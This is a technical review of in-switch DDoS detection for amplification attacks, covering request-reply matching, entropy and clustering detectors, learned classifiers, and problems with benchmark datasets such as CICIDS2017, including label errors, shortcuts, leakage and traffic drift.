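*In-Network Volumetric DDoS Victim Identification Using Programmable Commodity Switches* (Ding, Pederzolli and Siracusa, 2021) presents INDDoS, a detector built for Tofino switches that uses rows of bits to estimate how many different sources are sending packets to a destination. In simplified form, the switch hashes the destination address to choose a row and the source address to choose a bit in that row, which it sets to 1. Repeat packets from the same source set the same bit, so the number of 1s grows only when new sources appear. If that number passes a threshold, the switch flags the destination as a likely victim. Ding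 and colleagues found that the switch still ran at line rate. *INDDoS+* describes two ways to attack this kind of counting.

Another method measures how evenly packets are spread over addresses. The entropy of the destinations is H = −Σ p log₂ p, where p is each address's share of the packets. If eight packets go to eight different addresses, the entropy is 3 bits. If four of them go to one victim and the other four each go to a different address, the entropy falls to 2 bits. The entropy of the sources usually rises at the same time, because the attack packets come from many reflectors.

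*Watching Smartly from the Bottom* (Gutiérrez, Branch and colleagues, 2021) describes a P4 program that calculates both values. The program estimates how often each address occurs, looks up the logarithms in tables and raises an alarm when the entropy leaves its normal range. In tests on a software switch, it detected attacks within a few hundred milliseconds. Gutiérrez and colleagues expect the same accuracy on hardware. That is reasonable for the calculations, but the tests don't show that the program fits into the stages of a real chip.

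Both methods can mistake a busy DNS resolver for a victim. A resolver looks up names for many customers, so it normally receives replies from thousands of servers. An operator can exempt the resolver, but this leaves it unprotected, and resolvers are attractive targets. A memcached attack can go undetected because its amplification factor is so high that a few reflectors may be enough, which may keep the number of sources below the threshold.

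Even a correct alarm identifies only the victim, so the switch must still decide which packets to drop. A10 Networks advises limiting all traffic to a destination only as a last resort, because doing so also blocks legitimate traffic.

### Replies that nobody requested

The most direct way for a switch to recognise an amplification attack is to check whether the victim requested the replies it receives. *DIDA*, a 2020 design by Khooi and colleagues, counts the requests from each client to each server and the replies in the other direction. If a server has sent more replies than the client has sent requests, the switch treats the excess as an attack and drops it. Because the switch compares only totals, each unanswered request lets one forged reply through, but this makes little difference in a large flood.

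*Poseidon* also counts requests and replies, but its main purpose is to let operators write their own defence policies. According to Liu, Namkung and colleagues (2021), Poseidon's monitoring can count packets and add up traffic but cannot measure entropy or count distinct flows, while their own system, *Jaqen*, can do both.

Jaqen monitors traffic continuously on the switch and installs a defence only when the control plane detects an attack. In tests on a Tofino switch with 380 Gbps of traffic, it responded within 15 seconds, including a 10-second detection period. A 35-second flood would be 43% complete by then. Jaqen estimated an attack's volume with 97% accuracy if the attack made up more than 1.5% of the traffic, or 5.7 Gbps in this test. Most attacks in Cloudflare's half-year of data were smaller than a tenth of that.

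For DNS attacks, Jaqen matches replies to individual requests with a variant of the Bloom filter. A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. To store a request, the switch hashes its transaction ID and the client's address in several ways and sets the bit at each resulting position to 1. A DNS reply repeats the ID, so the switch can hash the same values and check the same bits. If any bit is 0, the filter does not contain the request. If all are 1, it probably does, but other requests may have set those bits.

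Jaqen replaces the bits with counters so that it can delete a request once the reply arrives. *ReAct* (Hay, Hogan and Landau Feibish, 2026) shows that a flood of forged replies can then cause the switch to drop genuine ones. A forged reply sometimes matches the counters by chance, and the switch lets it through and lowers them. When the genuine reply arrives, the switch reads a 0 and drops it.

Hay and colleagues tested their own version of Jaqen's filter on an NVIDIA SmartNIC, with 1,000 requests and 250,000 forged replies a second. When genuine replies took half a second to arrive, the filter dropped more than half of them. The filters in this test were at most 14 kilobytes each, and a switch could hold larger ones, which would produce fewer chance matches.

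Hay and colleagues' own system, ReAct, never deletes individual requests. It stores them in a series of ordinary Bloom filters and clears the oldest at regular intervals. A flood therefore cannot remove a genuine request, but some forged replies still match by chance. For a filter with m bits, n requests and k hash functions, the probability of a chance match is

p = (1 − e^(−kn/m))^k.

In the simulation by Hay and colleagues, each filter had 131,072 bits and two hash functions. With 7,000 requests in a filter, p is about 1%. ReAct checks two or three filters for each reply, so between 2% and 3% of forged replies should get through. The simulation gave 2.1% to 2.5%. However, they state a rate of 7,000 requests a second and an interval of four seconds, which would put 28,000 requests in each filter and let 23% to 32% of forged replies through. Their results fit 7,000 requests per interval,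 so an operator should size the filters with the formula rather than the stated rate.

### When the requests take another route

Matching fails if requests leave the network through one switch and replies return through another. This asymmetric routing is common in networks that have several providers or spread their load over several links. The switch on the return route has no record of the requests, so DIDA and Jaqen may drop every legitimate reply. Retrying does not help because the new request takes the same route, so a client can lose access to DNS completely. *ReAct* (2026), an article on the blog of APNIC, the Asia-Pacific internet registry, reports that this risk makes operators reluctant to use such defences.

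ReAct solves the problem by sharing requests between switches. DNS clients usually repeat an unanswered request with the same transaction ID. When a switch receives a repeat, it sends a copy to all the other switches. The switch that receives the reply can then match it to the request and tell the first switch where to send copies of later requests. Because the switches copy only requests, a flood of replies does not increase the number of copies.

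In a simulation with two switches, ReAct dropped nearly all the replies that returned through a different switch from their requests for the first five seconds, until the clients retried. Its performance was stable after ten seconds. ReAct uses 11 of the 12 pipeline stages when compiled for a Tofino switch, but the tests of asymmetric routing ran only in a software interpreter.

The method also depends on the protocol. An NTP client puts a new timestamp in each attempt, so a switch cannot recognise a repeated request. Hay and colleagues propose a workaround for NTP but leave protocols without any transaction ID, such as SSDP, to future work.

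### Grouping packets without labels

ACC-Turbo uses online clustering to group packets with similar header values as they arrive. It doesn't need a record of requests or examples of earlier attacks. Replies in an amplification flood share a destination and usually a source port, so many of them should fall into the same group even if the operator has no rule for the protocol.

*Aggregate-Based Congestion Control for Pulse-Wave DDoS Defense* (2022) presents the system as a defence against pulse-wave attacks, which consist of short, repeated bursts. The system runs on Tofino and gives suspicious packets lower priority in the output queue instead of dropping them. APNIC's *ACC-Turbo mitigates pulse-wave DDoS attacks using programmable switches* (2022) explains that these packets are lost only if the link is congested. The operator can therefore leave the system on all the time and doesn't have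 to wait for another system to detect the attack.

A popular software update can produce a large group of similar packets, just as an attack can, so the switch would give the update low priority too. This does no harm while the link has spare capacity, but on a full link the switch would drop this legitimate traffic first.

### Learned classifiers

*O'MINE* (Bardhi, Ji and colleagues, 2025) combines the labels produced by small neural networks on several switches, five in the main tests. Each switch adds its label and a weight to the packet. The last switch adds up the weights for each label and chooses the label with the larger total. If two switches with weights of 90 and 80 label the packet "attack" and three with weights of 50, 40 and 30 label it "benign", the totals are 170 and 120, so the last switch classifies the packet as an attack.

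A small packet then travels back along the path to update the weights. Switches that agreed with the final verdict gain as many points as there were switches that disagreed, and the others lose the same number. In this example, two switches gain three points each and the other three lose three each. O'MINE has no true labels for live traffic, so it rewards agreement with its own verdict. If several models make the same mistake, they can gain weight from it.

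Bardhi and colleagues group features by how easily a switch can obtain them. Simple features, such as ports, come from one packet header. Features of medium difficulty are counts, which the switch can keep in registers or compact approximate tables. Complex features include means, variances, minimums and maximums over a flow. Bardhi and colleagues consider these impractical at line rate, although Flowrest computes some of them on Tofino.

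O'MINE's main test does not follow this division. Five of the seven features chosen for CICIDS2017 are complex, such as the variance of packet length. On both datasets, some features also describe return traffic, so asymmetric routing would affect O'MINE as well as the systems that match requests.

The abstract gives an accuracy of about 98% and a false positive rate of about 0.22%, but the two figures come from different datasets. The table compares O'MINE with the most accurate of the five switches in each test.

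| Test | Best switch, accuracy | Best switch, false positive rate | O'MINE, accuracy | O'MINE, false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| UNSW-NB15, 14,038 samples | 88.80% | 8.85% | 95.40% | 1.19% |
| UNSW-NB15, 5,000 samples | 84.28% | 9.13% | 90.50% | 0.22% |
| CICIDS2017, 56,424 samples | 98.28% | 3.91% | 98.28% | 3.91% |
| CICIDS2017, 5,000 samples | 97.82% | 4.32% | 97.82% | 4.32% |

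Voting clearly helps on UNSW-NB15. On CICIDS2017 all five models have identical scores, so voting makes no difference, and the false positive rate is at least about 18 times the advertised rate. In the test with the 0.22% false positive rate, O'MINE also missed many attacks. Its accuracy of 90.50% means 475 errors in 5,000 samples, and at most 11 of these can be false positives, so at least 464 were missed attacks.

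Voting can also make the result worse. In a test with little training data and one deliberately faulty model, O'MINE reached 86.08% on 5,000 samples, while the best individual switch reached 93.74%. Under the same conditions, O'MINE did better than every individual switch on the larger test set.

These votes took place in software. For the hardware test, Bardhi and colleagues ran one model per dataset on an FPGA, a chip with reprogrammable circuits, connected to a Tofino switch. Weight updates took microseconds on Tofino switches. More importantly for amplification, their threat model consists of bots that send frequent requests to the victim, so the results don't show how well O'MINE recognises replies from reflectors.

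P4DDLe classifies flows in the control plane instead of the data plane. *Introducing Packet-Level Analysis in Programmable Data Planes to Advance Network Intrusion Detection* (Doriguzzi-Corin, Knob and colleagues, 2023) argues that averages and other flow statistics discard useful details, such as the flags and the order of packets. In P4DDLe, the switch collects these details for individual packets, groups them by flow and discards what the model does not need. It stores the rest in two buffers, so that the control plane can read one while the switch writes to the other. A convolutional neural network then classifies the flows using patterns in the sequence of packets.

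This design allows a larger model and lets it combine data from several switches, but the verdict has to wait until the data reaches the control plane. Doriguzzi-Corin and colleagues compared P4DDLe with a simpler method that stores packets in order of arrival, and P4DDLe missed fewer malicious flows. That result supports their way of collecting data, but it doesn't show whether the neural network does better than a rule.

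### What a trained model adds to a rule

A switch can limit large UDP packets from port 123 with only a few table entries and a rate limiter. The small decision tree in the previous section is a set of similar rules. Training a tree on ports and lengths can improve the thresholds, but not by much for NTP, because normal and attack replies differ so much in length.

A signed DNS reply that a client requested can look the same as one that an attacker triggered, so neither a better threshold nor a learned model can reliably separate them by the headers of one packet. Where both directions of traffic pass through the switch, matching replies to requests should work better than a learned classifier, because it checks directly whether the client sent a request.

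A model is more useful where matching is impossible, because it can combine signals that are unreliable on their own. It might also help with protocols for which the operator has no rule, although a model trained on DNS and NTP floods may not recognise attacks that use a new protocol. NETSCOUT's list includes the game Unreal Tournament, with an amplification factor of 2,464, and attackers change their preferred protocols, as the rise and fall of CLDAP attacks in 2026 showed. Clustering is more promising for detecting attacks that use new protocols because it does not depend on past examples.

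None of the switch studies described here compares a learned classifier with a tuned port-and-length rule on the same amplification traffic. Comparing their published results is not a substitute, because the studies used different traffic, platforms and metrics.

| Detector | Method | Test traffic | Platform | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy program | thresholds | CAIDA recordings | software switch | accuracy above 90% when the attack is 4% of traffic |
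| Jaqen | approximate counts and request matching | generated attacks | Tofino | false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 7.2% |
| ReAct | request matching | generated DNS traffic | software interpreter | more than 97% of attack replies blocked |
| Gutiérrez and colleagues' classifiers | random forest or nearest neighbours, in the control plane | replayed DDoS attack | software switch | accuracy of 93% to 96% |
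| O'MINE | neural networks with voting | UNSW-NB15, larger test set | software | accuracy of 95.40%, false positive rate of 1.19% |

Gutiérrez and colleagues describe both an entropy detector and learned classifiers in one article, but as separate experiments, so the classifiers' higher accuracy does not show that learning caused the improvement. Bardhi and colleagues compare O'MINE with three tools that do not use learning, but only qualitatively, and none of the three deals with UDP reflection. Hay and colleagues measure one matching method against another.

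Apostu, Gheorghe and colleagues (2025) observe in *Detecting and Mitigating DDoS Attacks with AI* that models often reach 99% detection in reported results, yet DDoS attacks remain very effective in practice. They attribute this mainly to overfitting to the available datasets. They expect that combining fast fixed rules with a separate model for each type of attack would be faster and raise fewer false alarms, but they find few systems that do this. For amplification, the combination would mean using port rules for NTP and memcached, matching DNS replies to queries where routing allows, and applying a model only to the remaining traffic.

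## What do the published accuracy figures show?

Flowrest and O'MINE scored at least 98% on the public dataset CICIDS2017, as did SpliDT on CIC-IDS2018, another public dataset. But Flowrest scored only 60.5% on ToN-IoT, using the same kind of model and switch. The score evidently depends on the dataset and task as well as the detector, so it is hard to interpret without knowing how researchers recorded and labelled the traffic.

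### Scripted attacks in a test network

A detector learns from examples with known labels. On a live network nobody can be sure which packets belong to an attack, so the makers of many public datasets carry out the attacks themselves. *Troubleshooting an Intrusion Detection Dataset* (Engelen, Rimmer and Joosen, 2021) describes how the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity did this for CICIDS2017. The institute set up a victim network and a separate attacker network, connected over the internet. Software agents trained on the behaviour of real people generated the benign traffic, such as web browsing, email and file transfers. The institute ran attack tools and scripts from one or more machines at set times. The attacks included password guessing, web attacks, botnet traffic and several kinds of denial of service.

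The recording covers five days, and the institute published it day by day, according to fkie-cad's overview of the dataset, *cic ids2017*. A test on a single day, like Flowrest's, therefore covers only the attacks scheduled for that day. A program called CICFlowMeter grouped the packets into flows and calculated about 80 features for each flow, including its duration and number of packets. The dataset has 2.8 million flows, 80% of them benign.

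The researchers gave a flow an attack's label if it ran between the attacker's address and the victim's address during that scheduled attack, without checking whether the flow contained anything malicious. Engelen and colleagues also could not tell whether the researchers had varied the settings of their attack tools. If the settings stayed the same, a model may learn one configuration of a tool and miss the same attack with other settings.

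The same institute's CIC-DDoS2019 concentrates on floods, including DNS and NTP amplification. Apostu and colleagues note that researchers usually design such datasets for general intrusion detection or for IoT networks instead, and that the DDoS attacks in them are mostly volumetric floods or attacks on web applications.

### Connections cut in two

A TCP connection normally ends when each side has sent a packet with the FIN flag to signal that it has no more data. CICFlowMeter ended the flow at the first FIN, so the remaining packets, usually an acknowledgement and the other side's FIN, became a second flow with the same label. Engelen and colleagues call these fragments "TCP appendices" and found that they make up 25.9% of the dataset. In the class for password guessing over FTP, a file transfer protocol, fixing CICFlowMeter cut the number of flows from 7,934 to 3,984, because about half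 of the supposed attacks had been the ends of other connections.

The timetable also produced misleading labels. In two out of three cases, the botnet's control server rejected the connection from an infected computer. These failed connections carried no botnet commands but were still labelled as botnet traffic. When an attack had brought a web server down, later connections from the attacker contained no web request but kept the attack label. Engelen and colleagues moved such flows to a separate category, "attempted". They also found that the tool for the largest attack class, DoS Hulk, was faulty because it signalled the server to close connections it was meant to keep open.

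Together, the corrections rebuilt or relabelled more than 20% of the original flows. (The published count of 447,362 attempted flows must be a mistake, because it equals the drop in benign flows after the repair of CICFlowMeter, and the attack classes lost only 9,103 flows to the new category.) Engelen and colleagues then trained a random forest on 75% of the flows in each version and tested it on the other 25%. The table shows some of the classes.

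| Class | Flows, original | F1, original | Flows, corrected | F1, corrected |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Benign | 2,271,326 | 0.99 | 1,823,964 | 0.99 |
| Botnet | 1,956 | 0.60 | 738 | 0.99 |
| Web password guessing | 1,507 | 0.77 | 151 | 0.95 |
| Cross-site scripting | 652 | 0.18 | 27 | 0.79 |
| SQL injection | 21 | 0.11 | 12 | 0.00 |
| All 15 classes, weighted by size | | 0.99 | | 0.99 |

The overall score was 0.99 on both versions of the dataset, although the forest missed 55% of the botnet flows in the original version and almost none in the corrected one. Botnet flows make up only 0.07% of the original dataset, so they hardly affect an average weighted by class size. Weighting all 15 classes equally gives an F1 score of about 0.81 before the corrections and 0.90 after. Even this average is unreliable, because some classes are tiny. The corrected dataset contains only 12 SQL injection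 flows, and the forest misclassified all three in the test set.

In the test that showed an improvement for botnet traffic, Engelen and colleagues counted attempted attacks as benign, which removed many confusing flows from the botnet class. This labeling is reasonable for a detector that looks at each flow in isolation, but an operator would probably want to know about a computer that keeps trying to reach a botnet's server, even if the server never answers.

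Lanvin and colleagues' *Errors in the CICIDS2017 dataset* (2022) also reports duplicated packets, packets in the wrong order and unlabelled attacks. Duplicates and wrong order distort counts and timing features. Unlabelled attacks are worse, because a detector that correctly flags one is marked as raising a false positive. Liu, Engelen and colleagues' *Error Prevalence in NIDS datasets* (2022) extended the examination to the dataset's 2018 successor, where Engelen and colleagues had already noticed faulty flows.

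The survey *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025) reports that corrected versions of both datasets now exist. A score on "CICIDS2017" can therefore refer to different collections of flows. A switch that builds its own flows from the packet recordings avoids CICFlowMeter's mistake with FIN packets, but its detector is still trained on wrong labels if the developers took the labels from the original files.

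### A model that recognises the attacker's computer

Even with correct labels, a model may learn a shortcut instead of the attack. In machine learning, a shortcut is a signal that separates the classes in one dataset but has no lasting connection with them.

The time-to-live (TTL) field in a packet header shows how this can happen. The sender sets it to a starting value, commonly 64 on Linux and 128 on Windows, and each router along the path subtracts one. Suppose the attacker's machine in a test network runs Linux, the ordinary users run Windows, and all of them are one router away from the switch. Attack packets then arrive with a TTL of 63 and benign packets with 127. A decision tree can separate them with a single threshold, and it will score 100% on any test data from this network.

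On another network, the same tree would label benign traffic from Linux computers as attacks and let attacks from Windows machines through. Port numbers can mislead a model in the same way. If the scripts send every attack to port 80 on one server and benign traffic rarely uses that port, the model may learn to label traffic to port 80 as an attack.

Engelen and colleagues found shortcuts of this kind in their random forest. It distinguished the appendices of different attacks by header length, packet count, smallest segment size and the initial TCP window, which is the amount of data a computer is ready to receive. These values came from the attack tools and were unrelated to the intended harm. The forest identified botnet traffic by packets with the RST flag, which refuse or abort a connection, so it had learned to spot rejected connections. In the corrected dataset, the absence of RST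 became an important sign of botnet traffic, so the new score of 0.99 may also depend partly on how this botnet behaved in the test network.

Shortcuts are a particular concern for switches. Features such as TTL, ports, TCP window and header length are attractive there because they take up no flow memory, but they are also among the most likely to identify a particular machine or tool.

One way to find shortcuts is to look inside the model. *The Sweet Danger of Sugar* (Zhao, Dettori and colleagues, 2025) reports that Jacobs and colleagues showed in 2022 that network security models can learn shortcuts, and proposed using decision trees to explain the models' predictions. Their tool, Trustee, trains a tree to imitate another model's predictions, so that an engineer can read the tree's thresholds and judge whether they make sense. This is useful for a neural network like the one in Brain-on-Switch,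 whose lookup tables contain only strings of bits. If the switch already runs a single decision tree, the engineer can inspect it directly, although a very deep tree is still hard to follow.

CICIDS2017 is not an isolated case. Flood and colleagues examined seven popular benchmarks in 2024 and found six recurring design faults, which *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) lists in its review:

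- limited variety in the features
- features that depend strongly on one another
- ambiguous ground truth, meaning that the correct label is unclear
- collapsed traffic distributions
- artificially generated diversity
- wrong labels

The rejected botnet connections in CICIDS2017 are an example of ambiguous ground truth. The review adds that these faults correlate strongly with poor performance in operational networks. Correcting labels can fix only part of the problem, because it cannot add variety missing from the recordings.

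### The same flow in training and test data

Researchers test a model on examples held out from training. If they split the data by packet, packets from the same flow usually end up in both the training and test sets. The model can then recognise the flow and repeat the label it learned, so its test accuracy does not show how well it would handle a new flow.

Packets from the same TCP connection are easy to link even when researchers remove addresses and ports. Each side of a connection starts counting its data at a random 32-bit sequence number, which rises with every byte sent. Suppose two training packets from a visit to a website have the sequence numbers 2,914,001,460 and 2,914,004,380. A test packet with the number 2,914,002,920 falls between them, so it almost certainly belongs to the same visit. The next visit will start at a different random number, so this range won't help identify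 it. The acknowledgement numbers for the other direction and the optional TCP timestamps link packets in the same way.

Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on models that first learn from large amounts of unlabelled traffic and then train on labelled examples. One task was to identify which of 120 websites an encrypted packet came from. With the data split into training and test sets by packet, a model called ET-BERT reached 97.4% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 19.5% when the researchers replaced the sequence numbers, acknowledgement numbers and timestamps in the test packets with random values. It was 52.2% when the model was also trained without these clues, so the model had found other patterns, some of which may also have come from leakage between the two sets.

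The study also covers YaTC, the larger model to which Brain-on-Switch sends uncertain flows. The table gives YaTC's accuracy after full training on each task. The last column gives its accuracy when it classifies whole flows from their first five packets.

| Task | Single packets, data divided by packet | Single packets, data divided by flow | Whole flows, data divided by flow |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
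| 120 websites | 98.2% | 36.6% | 77.3% |
| 16 applications, partly over VPN | 98.5% | 79.1% | 60.0% |

Leakage explains only part of the drop from 98.2% to 36.6%. For the tests divided by flow, Zhao and colleagues also cut the training set until every class had about the same number of examples. ET-BERT's score rose when they restored the original proportions in a test with whole flows. The experiment with random sequence numbers is cleaner evidence because it changed only the clues in the test packets.

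These results do not show that Brain-on-Switch's scores are inflated. Brain-on-Switch counts its training and test data in flows (7,835 and 1,961 for the botnet task), which suggests that each flow was kept entirely in one set. It also uses YaTC to classify whole flows, so the last column is the closest comparison, although the tasks differ. But Zhao and colleagues could not establish how the data were split for YaTC's original evaluation, and they criticise the use of the same datasets for pre-training and testing. YaTC's original scores are therefore an unreliable basis for predicting how well the server will handle escalated flows.

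In the same study, with the data divided by flow, a random forest using header fields reached a macro F1 score of 78.0% on the website task, while the best pretrained model for single packets reached 69.2%, even after full training. A small model that suits match-action tables can therefore beat a much larger one. However, the forest's score fell to 39.4% without IP addresses, because it had mainly learned which addresses belonged to which website, and that knowledge becomes useless when a site moves.

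### From one network to another

The most direct way to check whether a model relies on shortcuts tied to one network is to train it on that network and test it on another. This was difficult for a long time because both datasets need the same features and comparable labels. *GreenNIDS* (2026) describes how Sarhan and colleagues addressed this by converting several datasets to NetFlow, a common format for flow records. The scores quoted above for Flowrest, Brain-on-Switch, SpliDT and O'MINE come from training and testing within the same dataset, so they don't measure how well these detectors would transfer to other networks.

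Akem and Fiore (2024) came close to providing such evidence in *Towards Real-Time Intrusion Detection in P4-Programmable 5G User Plane Functions*. They ran a decision tree on a Tofino switch and replayed traffic from the 5G test network at the University of Oulu in Finland. Real users generated the benign traffic, mostly by browsing the web and watching live streams. One attacker machine at each of two base stations ran port scans and denial-of-service attacks against a server. The tree classified each packet by ten header fields. It reached a macro F1 score of 98.1% over eight kinds of attack and benign traffic, used 8% of the switch's ternary memory and took less than 500 nanoseconds per packet.

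The tree labelled only 0.014% of the benign packets as attacks. Its weakest class was a slow denial-of-service attack, with a recall of 87.1%. Akem and Fiore suggest that the low packet rate makes this attack hard to detect. But in their results the tree labelled almost no attack packets as benign, so it must have assigned the missed packets to other attacks, most likely the HTTP flood, which has the second-lowest score. These errors do no harm if the switch drops every kind of attack.

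Such a clean separation could mean that the tree detects attacks very well, or that it identifies the two attacker machines. The selected features, apparently listed in order of importance, begin with TTL, destination port and TCP window, and also include source port. A computer often picks a new source port for each connection, so the port can reveal which flow a packet belongs to. Akem and Fiore used 75% of the recordings for training and 25% for testing, but did not specify whether they kept all packets from a flow in the same set.

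The tree could have been trained on data from one base station and tested on data from the other, but the two datasets were merged before training. This would not have been a demanding test, since both stations belong to the same network, but it would have shown whether the tree depended on a particular attacker machine.

### Every packet or one in 4,096

AmLight is a research and education network in daily use that links the United States, Latin America and South Africa. Its switches can attach measurements to every packet as it passes, a technique called in-band network telemetry. In *Leveraging In-band Network Telemetry for Automated DDoS Detection in Production Programmable Networks*, Sahin, Bezerra and colleagues (2024) compared this full record with sFlow, which sampled one packet in 4,096. They recorded real traffic to a web server over six days in June 2024 and launched their own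 scans and floods against it. The models ran on servers, so the results concern the data that switches can supply, not the accuracy of a model inside a switch.

With full telemetry, a random forest wrongly labelled 126 of about 10 million benign packets as attacks and missed 186 of 1.7 million attack packets. With sampled data, it labelled all 8,790 benign packets correctly and missed 4 of 399 attack packets. The error rates are low in both cases, but the sampled data contained no packets from two attacks, which lasted one and two minutes, so no model could have detected them from this sample. Both attacks used SlowLoris, a tool that ties up a web server by holding many connections open with very little traffic.

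Sahin and colleagues also trained on the earlier days and tested on the last one, which included SlowLoris, an attack absent from the training days. With full telemetry, the forest again made almost no errors. This test rules out some forms of leakage but not all shortcuts, because the attacks ran against the same server on the same network. Queue length in the switch may be one such shortcut. It was among the five most important features for all four types of model, yet Sahin and colleagues report that the attacks rarely had a significant effect on queues. The models may therefore have used queue length as a proxy for when a packet was recorded.

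The results were worse when an automatic detector was tested on traffic replayed through a physical switch. Of 2,331 benign packets, the detector labelled 136 as attacks, a false positive rate of 5.8%. That is about 4,600 times the rate in the first test, even though the traffic came from the same network. The detector combined the votes of three models and waited for three predictions before deciding, which was meant to reduce false alarms.

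The two tests differ in their models, training data and sample size, so the cause of the gap is uncertain. Sahin and colleagues found that the errors were most frequent at the start of the benign replay and continued as new flows appeared. This is plausible because features such as averages and packet counts carry little information about a flow until several packets have arrived. Verdicts on benign traffic were also slow, taking 103 seconds on average, even though they replayed traffic much more slowly than a real attack would arrive. AmLight's full telemetry amounts to 30 gigabytes a minute, which is a practical reason to compute features inside the switch.

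### Scores for packets, flows and attacks

Recall in the AmLight test with sampled data also depends on whether it is measured by packet or by attack. On the last day, the forest correctly labelled every attack packet in the sFlow sample, which gave it a recall of 100%. But the sample contained packets from only three of the day's five attacks, so recall by attack was 60%.

Suppose an attacker sends a flood as a single flow of 10,000 packets and also scans 99 ports with one packet each, so that each scan packet is its own flow. Suppose also that a detector detects every packet of the flood but none of the scan.

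| What is counted | Detected | Total | Recall |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Packets | 10,000 | 10,099 | 99% |
| Flows | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Attacks | 1 | 2 | 50% |

All three figures are correct, but they measure different things. Recall by packet indicates how much of a flood the switch would remove. For intrusions, the number of attacks detected matters more, because a single missed flow can be enough to compromise a computer. For false positives, a score by flow is closer to what users notice, because dropping a few packets may break a connection.

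No fixed formula converts one kind of score into another. When the data were divided by flow, YaTC did much better on whole flows than on single packets in the website task, but did worse on whole flows than on single packets in the application task. The number of flows also depends on the software used to identify them. For example, CICFlowMeter split one connection into two.

The macro F1 score of 98.1% from the 5G study and the 0.974 from Brain-on-Switch are calculated over packets, while the scores that Engelen and colleagues report are calculated over flows, so ranking them all in one list would be meaningless. Even the two packet-based scores are hard to compare because the number and type of classes differ. *GreenNIDS* rightly calls for recording the experimental conditions alongside each score.

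### What public datasets can establish

Researchers have good reasons to keep using public datasets despite these faults. The datasets are ready to use, and they give different designs a "common yardstick", as *Survey of Network Intrusion Detection Methods* (2020) puts it. Parvez and colleagues could compare SpliDT with NetBeacon and Leo only because all three could run on the same recordings. If each team had used its own private traffic, nobody else could have checked the results.

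Real traffic would not solve the problem by itself. According to the same survey, researchers normally label datasets from real networks with external tools, which make mistakes. With scripted attacks, they at least know when each attack began and which machines took part. The AmLight researchers combined scripted attacks with real traffic that they assumed was benign. If a genuine attacker had targeted the web server during those six days, they would have counted the attack as benign traffic.

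A public dataset is well suited to measuring how much accuracy a model loses when engineers fit it into a switch. Akem and colleagues, for example, compared Flowrest's forest on the switch with its Python version. Wrong labels matter much less in this comparison because they affect both versions. They also matter much less when measuring memory use and latency.

Comparing the accuracy of different designs is riskier. If only one design reads TTL, it may score higher because the dataset contains a shortcut that the other can't use. A lead that persists across several independent datasets is more convincing, and researchers have many to choose from, since *A Survey of Network-based Intrusion Detection Data Sets* (2019) already covered 34. Many are old, however, and a high score on any of them is a poor guide to how often the detector would block legitimate traffic on a particular operator's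 network. A lead of one or two percentage points on CICIDS2017 is especially weak evidence, because corrections to the flows and labels alone raised the F1 score for botnet traffic from 0.60 to 0.99.

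## What happens to the detector when traffic changes?

A learned detector keeps the thresholds from its training until someone replaces them. Meanwhile, users adopt new applications, operators rearrange their networks and attackers change their methods. This change in traffic, called drift, can make the detector less accurate. Operators usually respond by retraining it, but they first have to notice the drift and get labels for the new traffic, and then have to rewrite tables that the switch is using to classify millions of packets a second.

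### Three kinds of change

The features of benign traffic can change. Suppose a video service moves from TCP to QUIC, a newer protocol that runs over UDP. A detector trained before the move, on data where large UDP packets appeared mainly in floods, may label the video as an attack.

The share of attacks can also change while each kind of traffic looks the same. The detector in the first section had a recall of 90%, a false positive rate of 5% and a precision of 67% when a tenth of all flows were attacks. If attacks fall to 1% of flows, 10,000 flows contain 100 attacks and 9,900 benign flows. The detector then finds 90 attacks and mislabels 495 benign flows, so its precision falls to 15%.

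Finally, the correct label for the same features can change. Suppose a company's technicians connect to its servers every night with a remote-control program, and the detector has learned that these connections are benign. The company then stops using the program, but intruders install it and connect at the same hours. Packet sizes, ports and timing are unchanged, but every one of these connections is now an attack.

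Researchers usually call a change in the distribution of the data "data drift" and a change in its meaning "concept drift", but they don't all use the terms the same way. Michel, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis*, use "concept drift" only for changes in the behaviours themselves and "data drift" when only their frequency changes. *CARAVAN*, a 2024 paper discussed below, counts the arrival of a new type of attack as data drift. A vendor's claim that a detector copes with concept drift is therefore unclear unless the vendor says which change it tested.

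### What unlabelled traffic can reveal

The move to QUIC is easy to see without any labels, because the share of UDP packets rises. A P4 program can attach a counter to each entry in a match-action table, so the control plane can read how many packets fell into each range. Suppose the three ranges in a packet-length table held 50%, 20% and 30% of packets during training and hold 35%, 15% and 50% now. One common measure of the difference is half the sum of the absolute changes:

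D = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (15% + 5% + 20%) = 20%

Here p and q are the old and new shares. A fifth of the packets would have to move to another range to restore the old distribution. Traffic also follows daily and weekly cycles, so the operator should compare a Monday morning with earlier Monday mornings rather than with Sunday night.

More elaborate tools use the same idea. Parallel Histograms through Time, which Michel and colleagues review, tracks the distribution of each feature separately, so an analyst can see which feature changed and when. TEDA-CDD compares a summary of current traffic with a reference summary. It needs little memory or computation, but its alarm applies to the data as a whole, so an analyst can't tell from it which feature was responsible.

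Unlabelled data can reveal a change in the share of attacks too, though less reliably. If recall and the false positive rate are known and have not changed, the operator can work back from the share of flows labelled as attack:

base rate = (share labelled as attack − false positive rate) / (recall − false positive rate)

In the example with 1% attacks, the detector labels 585 of 10,000 flows as attack, or 5.85%. The formula gives (5.85 − 5) / (90 − 5), which is the correct 1%. If a new protocol then doubles the false positive rate to 10%, the detector labels 10.8% of flows as attack, and the formula, still using the old rate, gives a base rate of 6.8%. The operator would conclude that attacks had become more common, although they still make up 1% of flows.

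No statistic computed from the features can reveal the intruders with the remote-control program, because the features haven't changed. Michel and colleagues make the same point in general terms and consider this kind of drift harder to observe and more damaging. To detect it, someone has to find out what the connections were for. A large shift in the distribution, on the other hand, may leave the verdicts as good as before. An operator who monitors without labels can therefore learn when to check the detector, but not whether it is wrong.

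### The rise and collapse of CLDAP floods

The mix of amplification attacks drifted sharply in 2026. CLDAP floods use exposed directory servers, mostly Windows domain controllers, as reflectors. According to Cloudflare, these floods rose by 580% between the first and second quarters and became the third most common type of network-layer attack. Cloudflare (2026) then reported that they fell by 99.5% in the third quarter, to 0.05% of attacks. DNS amplification rose by 215% in the same quarter, to 3.43%.

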